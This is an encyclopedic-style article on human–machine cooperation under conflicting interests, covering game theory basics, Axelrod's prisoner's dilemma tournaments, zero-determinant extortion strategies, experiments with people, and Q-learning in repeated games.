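# Cooperation between humans and machines when their interests conflict

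## Games of pure conflict, of shared goals, and of both

Cooperation between humans and machines under conflicting interests is a field of research between artificial intelligence, game theory and behavioural economics. It studies situations in which a person and a program can both gain by working together, but each could also gain by taking advantage of the other. Researchers build programs, let them play against people and other programs for points or money, and record how often the two sides reach an outcome good for both, and who loses when they do not. The work goes back to computer tournaments held in 1980 and now includes large language models, which are programs trained on text that can choose a move and also argue for it.

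In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and payoffs, which are numbers that represent how much each player values each outcome. Payoffs need not be money, and they already reflect any concern a player has for the partner's welfare. How the players' payoffs move together matters most for cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda written mostly by scientists at the AI company DeepMind, uses this relationship to arrange all games on a line. The line runs from games in which whatever raises one player's payoff lowers the other's to games in which whatever raises one also raises the other, with mixed-motive games in between.

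### Three small games

Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. Two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides match and the column player wins if they differ. In this table and those below, the first number in a cell goes to the row player and the second to the column player.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

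The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game.

In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff. A simple example is two drivers who meet on a narrow road and must each pick a side.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither driver cares which side it is, as long as both pick the same one. The only difficulty is to coordinate.

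The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a mixed-motive game, one in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play a game of this structure a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners and their sentences, to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. With the payoffs that researchers most often use, it looks like this:

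| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player defects by choosing the action that serves them at their partner's expense. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting is therefore the better choice in a single round whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A mixed-motive game is a social dilemma if all players do better when all cooperate but each has a reason not to.

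Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, separates two possible reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed is the hope of getting more than mutual cooperation gives (5 rather than 3). Fear is the worry of being the only one who cooperates (and getting 0, rather than the 1 from mutual defection). The prisoner's dilemma contains both. Lowering the 5 to 2 removes greed and gives the Stag Hunt, where nobody can beat 3 by defecting, but a player who doubts the partner may still defect to be safe. In Chicken, only greed remains. A lone defector gets 4, a lone cooperator gets 1, and two defectors get nothing, so each player would like to be the one who defects but does better to cooperate if the partner is certain to defect. Baumann adds a condition for all three games, that mutual cooperation must give each player more than taking turns at exploiting each other. The prisoner's dilemma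 above meets it, because taking turns would average 2.5.

Most games that are possible in theory involve some shared interest. If two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player makes pure conflict nearly impossible, because any two of the three can usually gain by joining against the other.

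### Why zero-sum games came first

A player of matching pennies who always shows heads will lose every time to an opponent who notices. If the row player shows heads with probability *p*, it earns an average of 2*p* − 1 against an opponent who shows heads and 1 − 2*p* against one who shows tails. The lower of these two payoffs is highest at *p* = ½, where both are zero. Tossing the coin therefore guarantees an average of zero against any opponent, even one who knows the row player's strategy. This is the minimax strategy, the one with the best worst-case average payoff. The highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself, whatever the other does, is its maximin payoff.

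Dafoe and colleagues list several further properties of the minimax strategy to explain why the field found two-player zero-sum games so tractable. If both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy alone. A computer can find a minimax strategy efficiently when the game is small enough to write out as a table. If there are several, every combination of the two players' choices among them gives the same result. A programmer who has found one doesn't need to know anything about the opponent.

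Chess and Go are too large to write out in full, but a program can approach good play through self-play, in which it plays both sides and shifts towards whatever wins. If the row player in matching pennies begins to favour heads, the copy on the other side will learn to show tails, and favouring heads stops winning. The copy exploits such weaknesses during training, before any human sees them. In games with hidden information, the two sides can cycle through the same strategies, and much of the technical work goes into damping these cycles. Poker programs did so with regret minimisation. The regret for an action is how much more a player would have won by always using it, assuming the opponent's moves stayed the same. If both players shift towards the actions with the most accumulated regret, their average play in a two-player zero-sum game approaches minimax.

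The famous victories of machines over people were all in games of pure conflict. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, people had long considered chess an ideal test of whether a computer could rival the human brain. The company's Deep Blue machine examined 200 million positions a second, looking ahead on the assumption that its opponent would find the best reply. On 11 May 1997 the world champion Garry Kasparov resigned the sixth and last game after 19 moves, losing the match by two games to one with three draws, according to HISTORY.com's *Deep Blue defeats Garry Kasparov in chess match* (2009). In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, a decade before many experts had thought it possible, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) by Hassabis, who runs DeepMind. Soon after, the programs DeepStack and Libratus beat human players at two-player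 poker.

Programs in this line of work are still reaching new milestones. Stratego, a board game in which both sides hide the identity of their pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a player of Texas hold'em. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe a program that beat the most decorated Stratego player in history by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws, after training that cost a few thousand dollars. The match shows the practical value of the minimax idea, because the champion was told that the program would not adapt to his play and had three weeks and twenty games to find a weakness. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.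 It ran on ordinary consumer hardware. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for the strategy game Generals.io in seven days on four graphics processors, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Partners who want the same thing

Researchers who wanted machines to help people turned first to common-interest games, and two of these became standard tests. In Overcooked, a video game, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn a joint reward for each dish they deliver. In Hanabi, a card game, the players build five coloured stacks in ascending order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and relies on a limited supply of hints from the others.

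Self-play works much less well in common-interest games. A program that practises the driving game with a copy of itself may settle on the left, and a second program trained in the same way may settle on the right. Each does perfectly with its own copy, but they crash when paired with each other. The rules of the game don't favour either side, so a program can't work out from them which convention an unfamiliar partner will use. A minimax player in a zero-sum game doesn't have this problem, because an unfamiliar opponent can't harm it.

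Researchers can use Hanabi to measure how much people rely on conventions. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how likely each card played was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and then subtracted the actual failure rate. Pairs of humans failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal information implied, so they must have inferred more from their partners' choices than the hints stated. The difference was 16.4 points for people playing with AI partners and −0.6 for pairs of simple rule-based programs. The human pairs came from an online platform whose community publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. A comparison among three AI partners is stronger evidence, because people played cards that were about equally risky by the literal measure with each of them, but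 failed 14.4 per cent of the time with the best partner and 34.4 per cent with the worst, an agent that does not reason about intent when it chooses hints.

The best scores at Hanabi keep rising, and Sokota and colleagues set new records for every group size from two to five players, but in these games a program plays with copies of itself. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) therefore tests Hanabi programs with simulated human partners, built from more than 100,000 recorded human games. Researchers have published over 700 papers on playing Overcooked with unfamiliar partners, and newer work aims to vary the kitchen too. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a program with many different partners in many generated kitchens. When it played with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained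 in, it scored higher than five rival programs, including four that had trained in those kitchens. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with AI partners, and scores were generally lower than when programs played together, which the paper attributes to differences in the participants' experience.

Cooperating in Overcooked or Hanabi is hard, but no player has a motive to cheat. A Hanabi player may misread a hint but has no reason to distrust it, because all the players share one score. Nobody gains by breaking a promise, so nobody needs to be deterred. Dafoe and colleagues give an example from traffic where interests only partly align. One driver wants to cross several lanes, and another is willing to make room, but only if the first doesn't stay in the gap. Both gain from this arrangement, but once the gap is open, the first driver may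 prefer to stay there. A machine that serves its owner perfectly shares its owner's interests, but it will face the same kind of problem as soon as it deals with other people or their machines.

### What safe play costs

Maximin play, which maximizes the payoff a player can guarantee, succeeded in chess and poker but is much less useful in mixed-motive games. In a zero-sum game, nobody can get more than the guaranteed amount against a flawless opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee at least 1 a round by always defecting, while a cooperator may get 0. But two players who always defect get only 1 each per round, while two who trust each other enough to cooperate get 3 each.

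Regret minimisation has the same problem. Suppose a regret-minimising program and its partner have cooperated for ten rounds and earned 30 points each. Constant defection would have earned the program 50 if the partner had made the same ten moves, so the program records a regret of 20 and moves towards defection. But a partner who met defection in the first round would be unlikely to cooperate in the next nine. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 existing algorithms across the two-player, two-action games. The regret minimisers, which are close relatives of the champion poker programs, did poorly.

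Repetition is what gives cooperation a chance. In a repeated game the same players meet many times and can react to what the other did. Take the harshest trigger strategy: cooperate until the partner defects, then defect for ever. (A trigger strategy offers a deal and punishes a partner who breaks it; milder ones punish only for a time.) Let δ be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Two players who use this strategy can each expect a total of

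3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now collects 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, where δ is the chance of another round. This simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both totals are 6. At 0.9, cooperation earns 30 and defection 14. At 0.2, cooperation earns only 3.75 and defection 5.25. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Since both will then defect in the last round, they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For this reason, Crandall and colleagues model long-term relationships as games that repeat for an unknown number of rounds.

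### Too many equilibria

Unfortunately, repetition makes many other arrangements stable too. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can produce almost any pair of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than its maximin payoff. The same threat sustains each of these arrangements, since a player who departs from the pattern gets 1 a round from then on.

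Some of these patterns are unequal. Suppose one player defects in every second round and the other always cooperates. The exploiter averages 4 and the victim 1.5. Permanent mutual defection would give the victim only 1, so a patient victim does better to tolerate the exploitation. The same is true as long as the exploiter defects in fewer than two-thirds of the rounds. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Unlike minimax strategies in a zero-sum game, these equilibria are not interchangeable. If each player holds out for the pattern that favours itself, neither pattern comes about, and both may end up defecting permanently. So a program that can compute every equilibrium still has to discover which one its partner has in mind, or persuade the partner to accept another.

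Researchers must also decide which of these outcomes count as cooperation. The answer looks obvious in the prisoner's dilemma, where one action is called "cooperate", but in other games no action has that label. Crandall and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which is the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains, where a player's gain is their payoff minus their maximin payoff. Some of the candidate outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma compare as follows.

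| Pattern of play | Average payoffs | Product of gains over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| One defects every fourth round, the other never | 3.5 and 2.25 | 2.5 × 1.25 = 3.125 |
| The players take turns at exploiting each other | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 |
| One defects every second round, the other never | 4 and 1.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Both always defect | 1 and 1 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

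The product is higher when the total is large and the split is even. It also avoids comparing one player's points with the other's, which would be hard to defend. Doubling all of one player's payoffs doubles every product in the table and leaves the ranking unchanged. The solution can also be for the players to take turns exploiting each other. If exploiting a cooperator earned 7 points instead of 5, taking turns would average 3.5 each, for a product of 6.25, and would become the cooperative outcome. Baumann's condition on social dilemmas excludes exactly this case.

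The Nash bargaining solution is one of several standards of fairness, and Baumann counts disagreement over such standards among the obstacles to cooperation. Crandall and colleagues treat it as a supporting measure and payoffs as the real test. In one of their studies with human players, the share of rounds spent at the Nash bargaining solution had a correlation of 0.909 with earnings.

### Did the field study the wrong games?

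Dafoe and colleagues think that AI research has focused too much on rivalry. They argue that pure conflict is rare among possible games and, they believe, rare in life, yet the celebrated results in backgammon, chess, Go, poker and StarCraft all come from games of pure conflict. A program cannot learn to cooperate in a two-player zero-sum game, because one player's gain is the other's loss. They also sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", and found that about 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning papers went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. Finally, they argue that timing matters, because cooperation depends on shared conventions and institutions, which are hard to change once many deployed systems rely on them.

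The case is good but weaker than it looks. The list of 144 games counts each game once, regardless of how often people face it. The paper calls its keyword sort a rough proxy, and even by that proxy most of the machine-learning citations went to something other than pure conflict. The count shows only that machine-learning researchers lean more toward pure conflict than economists do.

The zero-sum work has also been useful. It gave researchers an unambiguous measure of progress, since a program either beats the champion or does not, and no such test exists for a good partner. Its methods have also been used in other kinds of games. Dafoe and colleagues themselves note that other researchers used the poker programs' regret minimisation to improve results in mixed-motive settings, despite the weakness described above. Sokota and colleagues used one set of techniques for Stratego, Hanabi and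 *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Even the pessimistic guarantee is useful, because a program that tries to cooperate with strangers needs a fallback when they exploit it. Crandall and colleagues gave their program the maximin strategy as one such option.

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues saw the field turning towards cooperative games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, with a smaller movement towards mixed-motive games, including the alliance politics of the board game Diplomacy. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, find that the standard test suites for learning programs still favour full cooperation and full competition. They attribute this to theory, since full cooperation reduces to finding the best joint plan and full competition to minimax, while mixed-motive games allow neither simplification. Their own test suite contains twenty mixed-motive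 environments, four of which they fitted to real business relationships such as the alliance between Renault and Nissan.

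## 1980 to 2014: fixed strategies, from tit for tat to extortion

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, wanted to know how to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma well. Theory offered little help because the game has so many equilibria, so he invited experts to submit computer programs to play against each other. He reported the first tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Game theorists in economics, psychology, sociology, political science and mathematics submitted fourteen programs. Each program could see all previous rounds of a game before choosing whether to cooperate or defect in the next one. It played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the program with the highest average score won.

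Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with the simplest entry, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game, compared with 600 for constant mutual cooperation and 200 for constant mutual defection.

Tit for tat can't outscore its partner in any single game, because it never defects more often than its partner. It won the tournament by losing narrowly to some programs while earning about 600 points with many others, which would be impossible in a zero-sum tournament. Axelrod contrasted this with chess. Johann Joss of Zurich had entered the least complex program in a world computer chess championship and come last. For Axelrod's tournament, he made tit for tat slightly more complicated, which lowered its score.

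### Nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear

For a second tournament, Axelrod sent his analysis of the first to everyone who wanted to enter. He received 62 programs from six countries, most from computer hobbyists. This time the entrants did not know how long the games would last, so no program could plan to defect in the final round. Only Rapoport entered tit for tat, and it won again, as Axelrod reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980).

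In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod attributed this success to four properties. Tit for tat is nice, meaning it is never the first to defect. In the first tournament, the eight nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others scored 401. The lowest-scoring nice program used the harshest trigger strategy, defecting for ever after its partner defected once. Tit for tat is more forgiving. It retaliates once, then cooperates as soon as its partner does.

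The second tournament showed why a program also needs to retaliate. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second. One of its opponents, TESTER, defected every other round unless its partner retaliated, and tit for two tats never retaliated against alternating defections. TESTER came 46th because other programs did retaliate. The fourth property is clarity. A partner can soon recognise tit for tat and work out that cooperating with it gives the best score.

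Axelrod also simulated what would happen if programs spread in proportion to their scores. Tit for tat stayed in first place throughout. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew more common for about two hundred generations. By then the weak programs it exploited were disappearing, and by the thousandth generation HARRINGTON had died out too.

Tit for tat's success depended partly on which other programs entered. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the entries' original code and reran the tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random choices. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the reruns. Most of the others went to a program by Otto Borufsen, which resembles tit for tat but can break out of a run of retaliation. The field was unusually cooperative. Programs cooperated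 in 75 per cent of rounds on average, and many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit for tat. When the researchers added 209 newer strategies, Borufsen's program placed highest among the 1980 entries, in 16th, and most of the strategies above it had been optimised in advance by computers. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the different kinds. Axelrod had already written in his book that no strategy is best regardless of the others it meets.

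### One mistaken move

Tit for tat has a more specific weakness. In the table below, two copies of the same strategy play each other, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The first player defects by mistake in round 2, and there are no other mistakes.

| Round | Tit for tat | Generous tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | **D**, C | **D**, C | **D**, C |
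| 3 | C, D | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| 6 | D, C | C, C | C, C |

Each tit-for-tat player copies the other's last move, so a single mistaken defection passes back and forth for the rest of the game. Both players then average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to lead to permanent mutual defection. If mistakes are rare but keep happening, the pair spends about a quarter of a long game cooperating, half taking turns to defect and a quarter defecting together. Each player then averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins.

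Generous tit for tat sometimes cooperates after a defection. In the table, the second player retaliates in round 3, but the first still cooperates in round 4. A common version forgives one defection in three, which with these payoffs is the most it can forgive before occasional defection becomes profitable. A player who defects once gains 2 points, then has a two-thirds chance of losing 3 points to retaliation, so the average loss of 2 cancels the gain.

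Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 and changes it if that earned 1 or 0. After the mistake, the first player has earned 5 and keeps defecting, while the second has earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch, and cooperation resumes. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* that it did unexpectedly well in simulations of evolution. People seem to play in a similar way. According to *The Pavlov Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, 70 per cent of the participants in a 1996 experiment used strategies of this type. The strategy's drawback is that it cooperates every other round with a partner who always defects, so it averages half a point a round while the defector averages 3.

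Mistakes also change the tournament results. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, average cooperation in Axelrod's field fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program finished ahead of tit for tat. They add that the test is not entirely fair, since the entrants of 1980 had no reason to prepare for errors.

### Extortion

For three decades, this work seemed to show that repetition rewards fair dealing. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that it can also reward unfair play. The paper studied memory-one strategies, which take only the previous round into account. Four numbers define such a strategy: the probabilities of cooperating after both players cooperated, after only the partner defected, after only the player itself defected, and after both defected. In this notation,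 tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), generous tit for tat is (1, ⅓, 1, ⅓) and win-stay, lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1). A partner with a longer memory has no advantage over a memory-one player, because the partner could always have produced the same scores with some memory-one strategy.

Press and Dyson found that a player can choose the four probabilities so that, over a long game, the average payoffs satisfy

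(own payoff − 1) = χ × (partner's payoff − 1)

whatever the partner does. The 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, the player gains three times as much over mutual defection as its partner does. If χ is 1, the two payoffs are equal, and tit for tat is one of the strategies that achieve this.

For χ = 3, Press and Dyson give the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). The table shows where these numbers come from. The "excess" is the program's payoff above 1, minus three times its partner's payoff above 1, so it is positive when the program has received more than its threefold share.

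| Last round (program, partner) | Program's gain | Partner's gain | Excess | Chance that the program cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule in the last column takes the program's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, and adds one twenty-sixth of the excess. The program's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so over a long game these adjustments must average zero. They are proportional to the excess, so the excess must also average zero, which is the extortion relation. Press and Dyson prove it by setting a determinant to zero, and therefore call the whole family zero-determinant strategies.

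If the partner always cooperates, the program cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11 = 3.73 points, and the partner averages (7 × 3) / 11 = 1.91. The program earns more than it would from mutual cooperation, and the product of the two gains is 2.48, compared with 4 at the Nash bargaining solution.

A partner cannot average more than 1.91 points a round against this program. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1 point a round. Cooperating at random in half the rounds raises the partner's average to 1.52 and the program's to 2.56. Any change that raises the partner's score raises the program's by three times as much. A partner that adjusts its behaviour step by step to raise its own payoff will therefore tend to move towards full cooperation, and will accept the smaller share without comparing the two scores. Press and Dyson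 saw this in all their numerical trials, but did not prove that every such path leads to full cooperation. In the trials they show, which use an extortion factor of 5, the program ended with 3.94 and the adapting partner with 1.59.

The outcome may be different if the partner realises that the extortioner could change her strategy. Refusing to cooperate then makes sense as a way to demand better terms, much as a person might reject an insulting offer in a negotiation. But refusing works only if the extortioner can respond to it. Press and Dyson describe one who has fixed her strategy and gone to lunch, and so will not notice the protest. A computer program running a fixed strategy can be just as unresponsive.

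Extortion has its own weakness, because two extortioners who meet end up defecting against each other. Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, including several zero-determinant ones, to those in Axelrod's tournament. The overall winner was a generous zero-determinant strategy, which lets its partner earn at least as much as itself.

### People against extortionate programs

Press and Dyson's result applies to a partner who maximises its own payoff. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people behave that way. Sixty biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, for payoffs of €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing. The instructions did not specify the number of rounds or whether the partner was a person or a computer.

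Two programs were extortionate, with extortion factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous, falling short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by 3 and 1.5 times as much as the person did. Against all four, a person would earn most by always cooperating. The table compares each program's actual earnings per round with what it would have earned if the person had always cooperated.

| Program | People | If the person always cooperated | Actual |
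|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.37 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.33 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.30 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.30 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs beat the people they played. The strong extortioner's partners earned about €0.13 a round, while partners of the strongly generous program earned about €0.28. But the programs' own earnings ranked in the reverse of the order predicted in theory, and the two generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the two extortionate ones.

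This was because people cooperated in only 34.2 per cent of rounds with the extortionate programs, compared with 67.7 per cent with the generous ones. The gap widened as people gained experience. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation with generous programs rose from 53 to 76 per cent, while cooperation with extortionate programs rose only from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent, which could be due to chance. By the end, a third of the people facing extortion had stopped cooperating altogether.

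Cooperating 10 per cent less with the strong extortioner cost a person €0.011 a round and the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues describe this reduced cooperation as costly punishment and think that a wish for fairness was an important motive. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Money alone does not explain why people cooperated less with the strong extortioner than with the strongly generous program, because a person who switched from constant defection to constant cooperation could expect to gain slightly more with the extortioner (about €0.09 a round) than with the generous program (about €0.08).

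Simple reciprocity may be the explanation instead. People were almost four times as likely to cooperate if their partner had just done so. The extortionate programs opened with a defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a person who played tit for tat against the strong extortioner would eventually get stuck defecting. The same person would have cooperated with either generous program in every round. The experiment can't fully separate resentment of an unfair share from reciprocity, but either one is enough to defeat the extortioner.

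Later experiments suggest that extortion can pay under other conditions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reported a contrary result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Three further studies looked at people who tried to extort other people. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player had more power than the others, and the powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for those who did not. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less than generous ones in the game itself and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort but succeed only in games where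 extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down in the other games.

### Made for one game

All these strategies require someone to have studied the prisoner's dilemma beforehand. The probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 enforce a threefold share only for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit for tat needs no such calculation, but copying the partner works well only in some games. If two tit-for-tat drivers meet on a narrow road, one keeping to the left and the other to the right, they will both switch sides in every round and never get past each other. In a game where taking turns is best, two tit-for-tat players who begin by cooperating will keep cooperating and never take turns.

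These strategies also do not improve with experience. Hilbe and colleagues' extortioners used the same probabilities in round 60 as in round 2, although most of their partners were not giving in and a more generous program would have earned more. Crandall and colleagues later compared 25 algorithms across many games, in which such fixed strategies competed with programs that could learn.

One entry in Axelrod's first tournament, DOWNING, was already designed to learn about its partner during the game. It kept running estimates of how likely its partner was to cooperate after DOWNING cooperated and after DOWNING defected, and chose the moves with the highest expected long-term score. Its initial estimates treated the partner as unresponsive to its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Many programs retaliated, and DOWNING came tenth. Axelrod calculated that it would have won by a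 large margin if its initial estimates had been more optimistic.

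## 1996 to 2014: programs that learn during the game, and S++

DOWNING was built for the prisoner's dilemma. By the mid-1990s researchers were trying learning methods that did not have to be designed for a particular game. The best known is Q-learning. A Q-learner starts with only a list of the actions it can choose and estimates the value of each from the payoffs it receives.

The program keeps a table of estimates. Each row stands for a situation, such as "both players cooperated last round", and each column for an action. The number in a cell, called a Q-value, estimates the total payoff from choosing that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards, with each later round discounted by a factor δ. (This δ does the same work as the chance of another round.) Usually the program picks the action with the highest estimate, but now and then it explores by choosing at random. After each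 round it revises the one estimate it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate η (the Greek letter eta) sets how far one round can move the estimate.

This works well against a partner whose strategy never changes. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the partner plays tit for tat. Steady cooperation is worth 30. Defecting once earns 5, but the Q-learner must then accept 0 for one round to restore cooperation, so defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 30) = 29.3. A program that tries both actions often enough will find that cooperation is worth more. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites tested this in 1996, in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. All their Q-learners learned to play as well as possible against tit for tat, but they had much more trouble with other Q-learners.

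### A partner who keeps changing

The update rule treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, like a slot machine with unknown odds. This is accurate at any one moment, because each player faces a stationary environment made up of the game and the partner's current strategy (*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, 2026). But the partner is learning too, so its strategy will soon change, and the estimates will describe how it used to play. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) add that the partner's changes depend partly on the learner's own behavior, a dependence the update rule ignores.

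In the prisoner's dilemma this error favours defection. The simplest learner has no memory of earlier rounds. If its partner currently cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns an average of 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* and cooperating earns 3*p*, so defecting always earns 1 + *p* more. When both players learn this way, both defect more often, and *p* falls to zero for each of them. They end up with 1 point each per round, although each has measured its own payoffs correctly.

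A learner that remembers the last round can do better, but it easily gets stuck. Suppose two such learners have been defecting for a long time, with δ = 0.9 and η = 0.15. Every estimate in their tables is 10, the value of earning 1 point a round forever. The next table shows what one learner would learn from each possible outcome.

| Next round | Payoff + 0.9 × 10 | New estimate for the action just taken |
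|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 + 9 = 10 | 10 |
| This learner cooperates alone | 0 + 9 = 9 | 9.85 |
| Both cooperate | 3 + 9 = 12 | 10.3 |

If one learner tries cooperating while the other doesn't, cooperation looks worse to the one that tried it. It looks better only when both try it in the same round. If each learner chooses at random in one round out of ten, this will happen by chance about once in 400 rounds.

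In simulations reported in *Learned Collusion* (2023), two simple Q-learners defected for long stretches, with occasional peaks of joint cooperation. During each peak, they alternated between both cooperating and disorganised periods in which one or both defected. These periods lasted long enough to lower the players' value estimates, and the players fell back into defection. More experimentation helped them escape defection but also made cooperation harder to sustain.

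*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves, however, that two Q-learners can avoid mutual defection and arrive at win-stay, lose-shift if they learn in small steps and explore little. In the paper's simulations, cooperation disappeared when the exploration rate reached 0.2.

### Q-learners compared with people

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, tested whether Q-learners are worse at cooperating than people. They compared the two in the same twelve versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which combined three rewards for mutual cooperation with four values of δ. For each version they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners, in most cases until neither program had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds. The human results came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. People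 and programs never played each other.

With the standard settings, people cooperated more than the programs in all twelve versions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. It was largest with the middle reward and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the programs 0.35 per cent. When the programs explored fifty times as much, they cooperated more than people, but only where cooperation was already easy to sustain. At δ = 0.95 and with the two higher rewards, programs with a one-round memory then led people by two to four percentage points, and those with longer memories by up to 14. With the lowest reward, people still led by at least 32 points. In most of the harder versions, the extra exploration either left the gap between people and programs unchanged or widened it.

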